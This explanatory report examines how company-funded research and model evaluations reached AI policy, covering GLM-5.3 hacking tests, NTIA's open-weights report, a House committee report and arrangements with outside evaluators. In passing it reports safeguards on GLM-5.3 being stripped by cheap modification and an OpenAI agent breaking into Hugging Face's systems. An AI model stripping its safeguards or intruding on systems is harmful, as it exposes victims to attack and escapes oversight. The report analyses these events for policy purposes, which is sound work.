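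Z.ai's description of its model's hacking skill as "emergent" is another example of framing. The company said the ability had developed faster than it expected, but Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. By that account, the company intended the model to have this skill, even if it was surprised by how quickly the training worked.

### How much defenders' uses count

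The evaluators differ most in the attention they give to defence. Z.ai gave defence as its main reason for releasing GLM-5.3, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. UK AISI listed benefits of open weights, including private use, lower costs and safety research that needs access to the weights. Lower costs help attackers as well as small security teams. UK AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

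Fasano and colleagues conceded in their introduction that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, but they wrote much more about what defenders had achieved with Mythos Preview. Defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations, had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This total and Z.ai's 2,400 are the companies' own figures, and both are more useful if readers can check how many of the flaws outsiders confirmed.

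In the best-known defensive use of a GLM model, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in to its systems by an OpenAI agent. It did so because safeguards on American models had blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face profits from open models, so it had reason to publicise the episode, but the case still shows that strict safeguards can hinder victims as well as attackers. Anthropic's tests counted successful attacks on safeguards, and a matching test would count how often the same safeguards blocked honest defenders.

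The policy conclusions differ accordingly. UK AISI suggested combining several imperfect protections and urged organisations to strengthen their defences. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no recommendations section. A Lawfare column called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should concentrate on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. That result could support limits on release as well as faster updates from companies.

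### Stated interests and suspected motives

The evaluators do not state most of their interests. CAISI describes Z.ai's revenue and market value under the heading "Context", but does not mention there that the US government wants American AI companies to stay ahead. That interest is strong. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in the AI contest with China. UK AISI compared no British models, so it had less national pride at stake, and it disclosed that some of its researchers need open weights for their work.

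Fasano and colleagues introduce their findings by describing Anthropic's careful release of Mythos Preview, but do not mention there that Anthropic competes with Z.ai for customers. Most readers will know this, but an official who sees only the exploit counts in a briefing may not. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic also filed for a stock-market listing in late October. The filing gave Anthropic another reason to look responsible and ahead of its competitors, but it does not show why the company published the report a month earlier.

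Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives well before the GLM-5.3 report. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. CAISI's figures only partly support the sceptics. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%) but much worse on ExploitBench (40.7% against 57.2%).

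Anthropic said AI was improving so quickly that other developers would soon match Mythos Preview, so defenders needed a head start. GLM-5.3 bore out the prediction about other developers. Benchmark scores can't show whether the consequences will be as severe as Anthropic feared.

Lambert tried to answer it with evidence from after the release. Several weeks after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little sign of new harm, and he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. He still largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. Mowshowitz wrote in the same week that security testers, not criminals, had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and that this luck would run out.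 Neither could say how many of October's discoveries depended on an open-weight model, and the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on that number.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can rerun ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, because both the test and the weights are public. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 instead of using Z.ai's service. It reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on science and mathematics questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly.

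Anthropic's 56 exploits for Mythos Preview are much harder for outsiders to check than its 50 for GLM-5.3, because Mythos Preview is closed and only vetted organisations can use it. CAISI tested it through a cloud service with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* disclosed that the company had worked with the creators of ExploitBench to measure Mythos Preview, so CAISI's separate score for that model is especially valuable.

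Anthropic's second test, of 100 tasks, is even harder to check. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Vonk, while GLM-5.2 scored zero. The tasks come from open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google bug-finding programme, and Anthropic has described a similar test as one of its internal benchmarks. The four successes show that GLM-5.3 can complete some tasks that its predecessor did not, but they are too few to estimate how often it would succeed on other tasks.

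One advantage of private tests is that a model is less likely to have seen the answers during training. In CAISI's coding tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software problems, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own private test, it scored 42% against 61%, a much larger proportional gap. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so familiarity with public code may not explain the whole change. But Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, and on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

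## How policymakers used company-funded research

Official documents seldom mention that a claim began with a company. A finding can reach a lawmaker through a trade association's letter or a think tank's testimony, and lose its funder's name on the way. Readers can recover the name by working backwards from the official text:

1. Find the note attached to the claim, if it has one, and open the source.
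2. If that source is a letter, a submission or a testimony, look up what it cites for the same claim. Continue until you reach the people who did the measuring.
3. Find out who paid them and what the payer stood to gain.
4. Compare the wording at each step, because claims often grow stronger as people repeat them.
5. Check the dates. A study can't have shaped a decision that officials made before it came out.

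A citation does not show that company-funded research changed officials' minds, because they may have decided first and looked for support afterwards, or cited the document for something other than that research. The Abundance Institute's *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cited reports by the software companies GitHub and Synopsys. Synopsys had found open-source code in 96% of the code bases it reviewed. NTIA's chapter on competition quotes the submission only on how shared weights spare users the cost of training a model, and does not include the companies' figures.

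Agreement between a think tank and an agency is also weak evidence that the think tank influenced the agency. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) urged NTIA to take an "evidence-based approach" and not to restrict open models. NTIA's advice matched on both points, but its competition chapter never cites the think tank, and the digital-rights group CDT had given NTIA similar advice.

### The call for comments

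NTIA wrote its July 2024 report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights because a presidential order required it. NTIA asked the public for comments in February 2024 and later counted 332 written responses (NTIA, 2024). The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave the number as 362, but NTIA's own count is safer to use.

There appears to be no official breakdown of how many comments came from companies, and a count would be a poor measure of how much they contributed to the argument. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) counted as one comment, although SIIA is a trade association with about 375 member companies. Meta's submission (2024) also counted as one, although its recommendations begin on page 47.

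### Whom NTIA quoted on competition

*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the chapter on economic effects in NTIA's report, cites 21 of the submissions in its notes. At least five of those came from companies, and all five companies benefit when models are open.

| Company | What NTIA cited it for | How it gains from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Open models let developers compete with the largest companies; relying on a few closed models is risky | It invests in start-ups that can build on them |
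| Hugging Face | Open models run on more kinds of hardware, and other researchers can check results | It hosts them |
| IBM | Open models make it easier to enter the market; thorough safety testing needs access to weights | It releases them and sells consulting |
| Intel | Start-ups can build prototypes without much capital | It sells chips |
| GitHub | More varied developers can take part; researchers have made models more efficient | It hosts open-source code |

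None of the 21 submissions came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had more to gain from closed models. The notes don't include Meta's submission either.

However, companies did not dominate the chapter. NTIA cited CDT in seven notes, more than any other commenter, and the research organisation RAND in five. It also quoted RAND making much the same argument about safety testing as IBM, so the argument did not depend on a company that gains from it.

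NTIA's sources were less independent of one another than its notes suggest. Six notes cite the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that set out the marginal-risk framework. Its authors included people from GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, CDT and Mozilla AI, and NTIA also cites submissions by the first four organizations and by Mozilla. It also quotes a submission by Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's lead authors, and colleagues. An official who counted the notes could mistake the view of one connected group for broad agreement.

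At one point NTIA credits the paper to "some academics", although four of its authors worked for companies. NTIA cites it there for the claim that developers of open models generally can't see how people use them, and so can't use that information to improve the models. Those companies would not have wanted to promote this claim, so the label did no harm here. But it would also have hidden the authors' interests if the claim had favoured their employers.

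NTIA did not flag the commenters' interests either. It identified Andreessen Horowitz only by its nickname, "a16z". It also did not explain beside the quotations how the firm could profit from open models, which an economist would probably know but a congressional aide might not.

The chapter discusses companies' motives as an economic question, not as a reason to doubt their evidence. It quotes researchers who argue that technology companies use open source to set standards and benefit from unpaid contributors. It also quotes a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that large developers may abandon openness once it has served its purpose. Meta moved away from open weights in April 2026, but only for a few months.

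### How "trillions" got into the report

NTIA writes that sharing open-source software "has added trillions to the global economy", citing *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. The paper estimates that companies would lose $8.8 trillion in the unlikely case that each had to rewrite the code itself, but NTIA presented this estimate as money the economy had gained.

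NTIA also did not mention Nagle's research grants from the Linux Foundation. It was otherwise careful, applying the claim to ordinary software rather than AI and citing research in the next sentence that links open source to greater global inequality.

The economic study that Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation came out ten months after NTIA's report, so NTIA could not have used it. The study's launch in Washington and Nagle's later appearance in a congressional office building gave lawmakers' staff a chance to hear its figures, but neither event is evidence that anyone put them into a bill.

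### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA was more cautious about the benefits of open weights than the companies it quoted. It thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because few organisations can afford the computing power to train one. It warned that they could make competition look stronger than it is. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that relying on a few closed models could let one failure spread across the economy, and NTIA added that a single very popular open model might create a similar dependence.

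It also considered whether society could get the same benefits another way. Citing RAND and another commenter, it noted that giving researchers controlled access to a closed model might provide some of the benefits of a public release. Most company-funded economic studies leave out this comparison.

NTIA applied the idea of marginal risk throughout its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of open weights, and in its fact sheet (2024) it recommended active monitoring instead.

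NTIA's main reason was that the evidence was poor. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly what future models will be able to do. NTIA admitted it could offer "relatively little insight" into those models. It therefore wanted the government to gather evidence, improve research methods and prepare possible responses to different risks.

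Companies that release open weights got the result they wanted without needing a persuasive study, because NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions and good measurements were scarce, as Kapoor and colleagues had found. NTIA's choice is easier to defend than a permanent promise not to regulate, because it included a plan to collect the missing evidence.

### California's demand for evidence

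A similar argument took place in California a few weeks later. The state legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Meta, which releases model weights, opposed the bill. Companies that sell access to their models disagreed about it. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the costs.

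Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill addressed, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and said that rules for AI should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Lofgren and Newsom don't cite a study in the quotations, so a reader can't trace their claims to a company and has to check them against the research as a whole. The claim about evidence was fair in 2024, but largely because researchers had made few good attempts to measure marginal risk.

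Casper and colleagues criticised the letter by setting an extract from it beside the 1965 tobacco testimony and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, removing the identifying words and asking readers to guess the sources. Readers can infer little about motives from the resemblance, because legislators who sincerely think the evidence for a bill is weak will use much the same words.

Casper and colleagues warn readers not to draw conclusions from quotations taken out of context. The warning applies to their own quotation from Newsom, which joins several fragments and adds words in brackets. Newsom also had objections that did not depend on more research. He complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether people were using them in risky settings.

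After the veto, Newsom asked the academics Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead work on a better-founded approach. In June 2025 their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It took a broader view of evidence than Lofgren's letter, arguing that simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards and lessons from other industries should count as evidence, along with harm that has already happened.

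The group said that evidence of dangerous capabilities had grown since the veto, and relied partly on safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models. So after Newsom asked for empirical evidence, the state got some of it from companies it might regulate. Those findings were partly against the companies' interest because they strengthened the case for rules, but they were also advertising for the models' capabilities.

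Casper and colleagues had criticised Li, a co-founder of World Labs, and other "Path" authors for not disclosing company ties. Bommasani, the lead author of "A Path", was also a lead writer of the state report. Yet the group recommended more transparency from developers and more testing by outsiders, much as Casper and colleagues wanted. The ties were worth knowing about, but readers could not have reliably predicted the group's recommendations from them.

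### The House report's unnamed developer

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, released a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (Select Committee on the CCP, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

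The chairmen write in their foreword that "an American frontier AI developer" had tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The unnamed developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The chairmen describe Mythos Preview as an American model "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier.

The developer is almost certainly Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues published the company's study of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 29 September. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they said Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The phrase "autonomously build" also appears in both texts.

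The foreword doesn't name Anthropic as the developer that tested the Chinese model. Anthropic also made Mythos Preview and decided not to release it generally, but someone reading the foreword could easily think that somebody else had judged it too dangerous. The passage also doesn't mention that Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai. Even if a note elsewhere in the report names Anthropic, an official who reads only the foreword won't see it.

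Anthropic's finding is fairly well supported, since scores from Z.ai and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, suggested a similar result. The chairmen would therefore have lost little by naming the company.

The foreword does cite government evidence alongside the finding, reporting that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. This is consistent with Anthropic's result but does not confirm it, because the best open-weight model could still be well behind Mythos Preview.

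*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's article about the report, credits "a NIST and frontier-developer assessment" with finding that the model can build exploits by itself. A reader would probably conclude that a government agency and a company had both made that finding.

### How strongly the evidence supports the House report

The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" American ones in areas such as cybersecurity. Their own comparison implies a gap of about five months. CAISI (2026) judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched the general ability of an American model about six months older, and other estimates of the gap in hacking ranged from four to seven months. The gap may therefore have narrowed by a month or two, or not at all. The chairmen's argument would have been stronger if it had focused on what GLM-5.3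 can do, because a dangerous skill matters whether Chinese models are five or seven months behind.

Bot Mutiny writes that, according to the report, the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. The 95% starting rate seems to contradict Anthropic's description of the model as lacking meaningful safeguards. Both could be right if the 95% refers only to openly malicious requests, which GLM-5.2 also mostly refused in CAISI's tests.

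In the foreword, the chairmen also cite evidence of actual harm, which doesn't depend on a company's benchmark. According to public reports, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. To estimate the marginal risk, an investigator would still have to find out whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools.

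Companies under investigation provided some of the most useful evidence. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, answered the committees' questions about the Chinese models they use. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models for uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. DoorDash said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

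The foreword says only that replacing such models "can take months of work". It also mentions the $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from telephone networks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. That might happen if the models spread much further, but DoorDash's answer suggests switching is now fairly easy in most cases. DoorDash has a reason to appear flexible, since a company that could not stop using Chinese models would look careless. It also has a reason to stress the hard cases if it wants to avoid a sudden ban.

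The report cites Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on the leading website for open models over the previous year as evidence of how widely people use them. Like Meta's download count for Llama, this figure doesn't show how much people use the models after downloading them.

### Which recommendations the hacking test supports

The report's 12 recommendations include a programme to build American open-weight models, records of which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver. Different parts could appeal to companies with opposed interests. Meta and Nvidia would gain from support for American open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if federal contractors stopped using cheap Chinese ones.

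Anthropic's study is a good reason for the government to test Chinese models and for organisations to strengthen their defences. It does little to support a ban on federal use, because criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a federal contractor uses it. Evidence about how the model affects its users is more relevant to such a ban. The report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

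Anthropic's study also cannot have prompted Congress's interest, which began months earlier. The committees opened their investigation in April, before GLM-5.3 existed. On 6 September, three weeks before Anthropic published, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

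Two representatives introduced another bill, H.R. 10670, on 1 October, two days after the study. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the bill would stop the federal government from using AI models by developers in countries such as China, and from buying software built on those models. The timing is weak evidence that the study prompted the bill, because legislators usually need more than two days to draft one. Zhou also describes a proposed section of the Senate's defence bill that names ten Chinese developers and covers models derived from theirs. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, and Zhou found no general ban on commercial use.

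### How one accusation reached the committee twice

The House report also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies forbid this in their terms of service. The accusation is hard for outsiders to check because the companies making it hold the account records.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House China committee about competition with China. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the committee on 16 April. His notes cite OpenAI's letter and documents from Google, Anthropic and xAI, and he also quoted a 2025 report by the committee. The institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also cites the four companies for the claim that Chinese developers had distilled the companies' models.

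A committee member could have heard the accusation from OpenAI, a think tank and the committee's own earlier work, and thought that three sources had confirmed it, although at least two of them relied on companies' accounts. Mahmood named the companies in his notes, which makes his claim easier to trace than the one about the unnamed developer.

Bot Mutiny reports that by November the chairmen were citing an advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale. The advisory is a stronger source than the chairmen had before, and it adds to the evidence because the agencies may have intelligence that companies lack. But the agencies probably also used the companies' records, so the advisory is probably not entirely independent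 confirmation.

These accusations could be true and still serve the accusers' interests. Officials are more likely to restrict Chinese models if they believe the models' quality comes from copying, and restrictions would leave companies that sell closed models with less competition on price.

### What lawmakers learn about funding

The rules on disclosure to lawmakers and agencies often don't cover company money. For example, House Rule XI requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that they or the organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months, if it relates to the subject of the hearing. Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

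Suppose a think tank received $50,000 from the Commerce Department for research on AI and $500,000 from Nvidia for its general work. If one of its analysts testified on its behalf about open-weight models, the analyst would have to list the Commerce Department's grant on the disclosure form, but not Nvidia's donation. An analyst who also advised Together AI would have to list that role, but not any shares they owned in the company.

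| Setting | What people must disclose about funding | What the rules can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing in the US House | Federal and foreign-government money; posts as director, officer or adviser | Company donations and shares |
| Written comments to US agencies | Generally nothing | Who paid for the comment or the studies it cites |
| EU Transparency Register | For non-commercial groups, the name of any donor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget | Large gifts to groups with large budgets |

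Some commenters volunteer part of the information about who funds them, as SIIA did when it told NTIA how many companies it represented. Otherwise, an official has to research each commenter's donors, which would be a lot of work for an agency with 332 submissions to read.

The EU's register is for organisations that try to influence EU policy, including think tanks. The threshold for naming a donor is 10% of the organisation's budget, so small groups that depend on one company have to name it. A group with a budget of €300,000 would have to name Meta if it gave €50,000, but a think tank with a budget of €4 million could accept €390,000 from Meta without naming it. The Washington think tank ITIF names nearly all its donors above $10,000, which is more than the EU rule would require of an organisation its size, but it doesn't disclose the amounts.

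The House rule covers only witnesses at hearings, not private meetings. The two chairmen write that their committees consulted "frontier AI developers" and held closed-door roundtables with industry representatives. Attendees presumably knew who employed the speakers, but the public can't tell from the foreword which companies took part, or whether Anthropic was one of them.

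## Safeguards for research that needs company money

Researchers who accept company money, and officials who commission studies that need a company's help, have the most bargaining power before they sign the contract, because the company may afterwards control the data, the computing budget and the schedule. The safeguards below follow the order of a study, from choosing the question to explaining the sponsor's role. Each leaves gaps. For example, registering a study plan does not prevent the sponsor from picking a question because the answer is unlikely to hurt the company.

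### Who picks the question

The usual remedy for a sponsor that funds only convenient questions is to put a committee of scientists between the money and the researchers.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, has studied air pollution this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers each provide about half of its core budget. One committee of outside scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in the selection, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with them.

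HEI's best-known test began with a 1993 Harvard study, which found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. When the government proposed stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups attacked the study and demanded its confidential data. HEI, which vehicle makers helped fund, arranged for a separate team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 that team put the difference at 28%, confirming a finding that the vehicle makers had good reason to dislike.

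American cigarette companies had set up a similar-looking body in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. It also had a board of outside scientists, which reviewed grant applications and funded some sound research. But much of the money went to studying the general biology of disease, not whether cigarettes caused it. The companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the board. In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had used the council in a scheme to deceive the public about smoking.

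Tobacco companies founded another body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero reported in 1996 that some of its projects went through peer review, while others needed only the approval of its directors, who came from the industry. The projects without peer review supported the industry's position more often.

HEI had no such way around its safeguards, and one of its two main funders had reason to want pollution measured accurately. The cigarette makers competed for customers, but they all gained from doubt about the harms of smoking, so pooling their money did not balance their interests. A research fund paid for by Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face would have the same weakness. Adding Anthropic and a government agency would bring the fund's mix of interests closer to HEI's.

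Even HEI depends on its funders' willingness to keep paying, and one celebrated reanalysis doesn't show that its studies are less biased on average. Funders of a similar body for AI could commit their money for five years, so that none could leave after the first unwelcome result. A small project can't support two committees, but its researchers can seek funding for a broad topic, choose the question themselves and publish any questions the sponsor turned down.

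### A plan registered in advance

Pre-registration makes it hard for researchers to change the baseline, the main outcome or the threshold once they have seen the scores, but it doesn't reveal tests run before the plan was registered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies can test study designs privately and then publicly declare the one most likely to give the result they want. A developer could test its unreleased model against five baselines, then pay a university to repeat the most favorable comparison under a pre-registered plan. The plan therefore needs to list the related tests the sponsor has already run.

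Registration can also preserve a bad design. In experiments on social media, researchers often ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks, which may miss harm that builds up over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe a Twitter study of notes that users write to correct misleading posts. The company measured how much a note reduced engagement after it appeared, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. Registering the plan would have fixed neither problem, so someone with no stake in the result should review the plan before it is registered.

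Studies of open-weight models also need a rule for competing models released during the study. Such releases changed OpenAI's biology baseline while the company was testing gpt-oss. A study plan could require comparisons with the best open models available on both the first and last days of testing.

### Access, and Meta's election studies

Researchers need enough access to check what the company tells them, because otherwise the company can shape the findings by choosing what to show them. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are the best-documented attempt to solve this problem in technology research.

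Seventeen outside academics worked with Meta's staff on experiments involving Facebook and Instagram users. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But its employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses, because the company did not give outsiders direct access to users' records.

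The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but questioned the researchers' independence and said the arrangement should not be a model for future work. The academics did not know enough about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and Meta's staff had no clear incentive to tell them.

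One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the company to log and disclose every change to the product during the study. For a hosted AI model, that would include changes to the filters around it.

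### The right to publish

Publication control is a sponsor's right to approve, delay, redact or stop publication. A right of approval is the most dangerous because the company can block publication of a result without giving a reason. Technology companies generally hold this right over research by the scientists they employ. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models, though Google described her departure as a resignation.

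University researchers can usually get better terms. A reasonable contract gives the sponsor a fixed period, often 30 to 60 days, to point out confidential information or apply for a patent. If the sponsor doesn't respond in that time, it is assumed to consent. The contract also lets the researchers publish whatever they found and guarantees the remaining payments, since a company that can stop funding after a bad interim result has almost as much control as one with a veto.

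Even a 30-day notice period may be too long for open-weight models. If a team had finished testing GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai announced it and owed the company a month's notice before publishing, its warning would have come out about two weeks after the weights. Contracts for pre-release testing should therefore let researchers report serious findings to a government testing body immediately.

### Open data, outside review and the sponsor's role

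When researchers publish their data and code, outsiders can check whether the conclusion holds with a different baseline. But they can't repeat analyses that the team tried and deleted. Some material can't be made public. Meta's election data contain private information, so a University of Michigan archive gives de-identified versions to researchers who apply. In a biology study, the examples used to make a model more dangerous could help an attacker. Instead of publishing them, the researchers could give them to a government laboratory that can repeat the test.

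Outside reviewers can catch errors and conclusions that go beyond the results. They are less useful if the sponsor chooses them or limits what they may ask, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss study. Even good reviewers miss errors. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that a default setting in their statistical software had exaggerated a result HEI had already reviewed and published. After the correction, the estimated rise in deaths for a standard increase in particle pollution fell from 0.41% to 0.27%. HEI published the corrected analysis. A sponsor that liked the original result might have resisted doing so.

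The last safeguard is a statement that describes the sponsor's role as well as naming the sponsor. "The funder had no role in the analysis" can be true even if the funder chose the question and the baseline. A better statement would read: "Meta proposed the topic. We chose the baseline. Meta saw the draft for 30 days and asked for two changes, and we made one." Someone at Meta would know if any of this were false, so it is riskier to write than a vague assurance.

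### The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

Companies that sell closed models have faced the same questions with evaluators, the outside groups that test models and check safety claims. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

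*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to sources, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October. The sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

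The agreements that followed are public enough to compare. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

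OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit by staff whom OpenAI must approve, and says that their access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The table includes Apollo's publication terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

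| Evaluator | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic has no veto | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Firms new to Anthropic | Potentially a whole report, since Anthropic reviews and approves them at first | Unclear |
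| Transluce, at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models that only OpenAI uses | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions limit its conclusions |

The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay is easy to defend if it gives the company time to fix a flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a fixed end date so that it can't block publication indefinitely.

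Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee said a safety test was rushed, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

METR has already published under one of these arrangements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a believable reason. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders most need to see evidence for themselves when it can be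 read in more than one way.

METR reports that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories the company had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under older terms. Either way, readers should rely on the conditions printed in a report rather than on the company's announcement.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redacting evidence gives a company less power than deciding the conclusion would, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement rather than check it.

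### Money and goodwill

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says the group takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

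Researchers who refuse a company's money still need its goodwill. METR has been more open about this pressure than most sponsored researchers are. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026, it wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". If companies can leave unannounced, readers may see only the results of those that were happy to stay. METR also removed some supporting details without noting each removal, because it judged that the removals did not change its conclusions.

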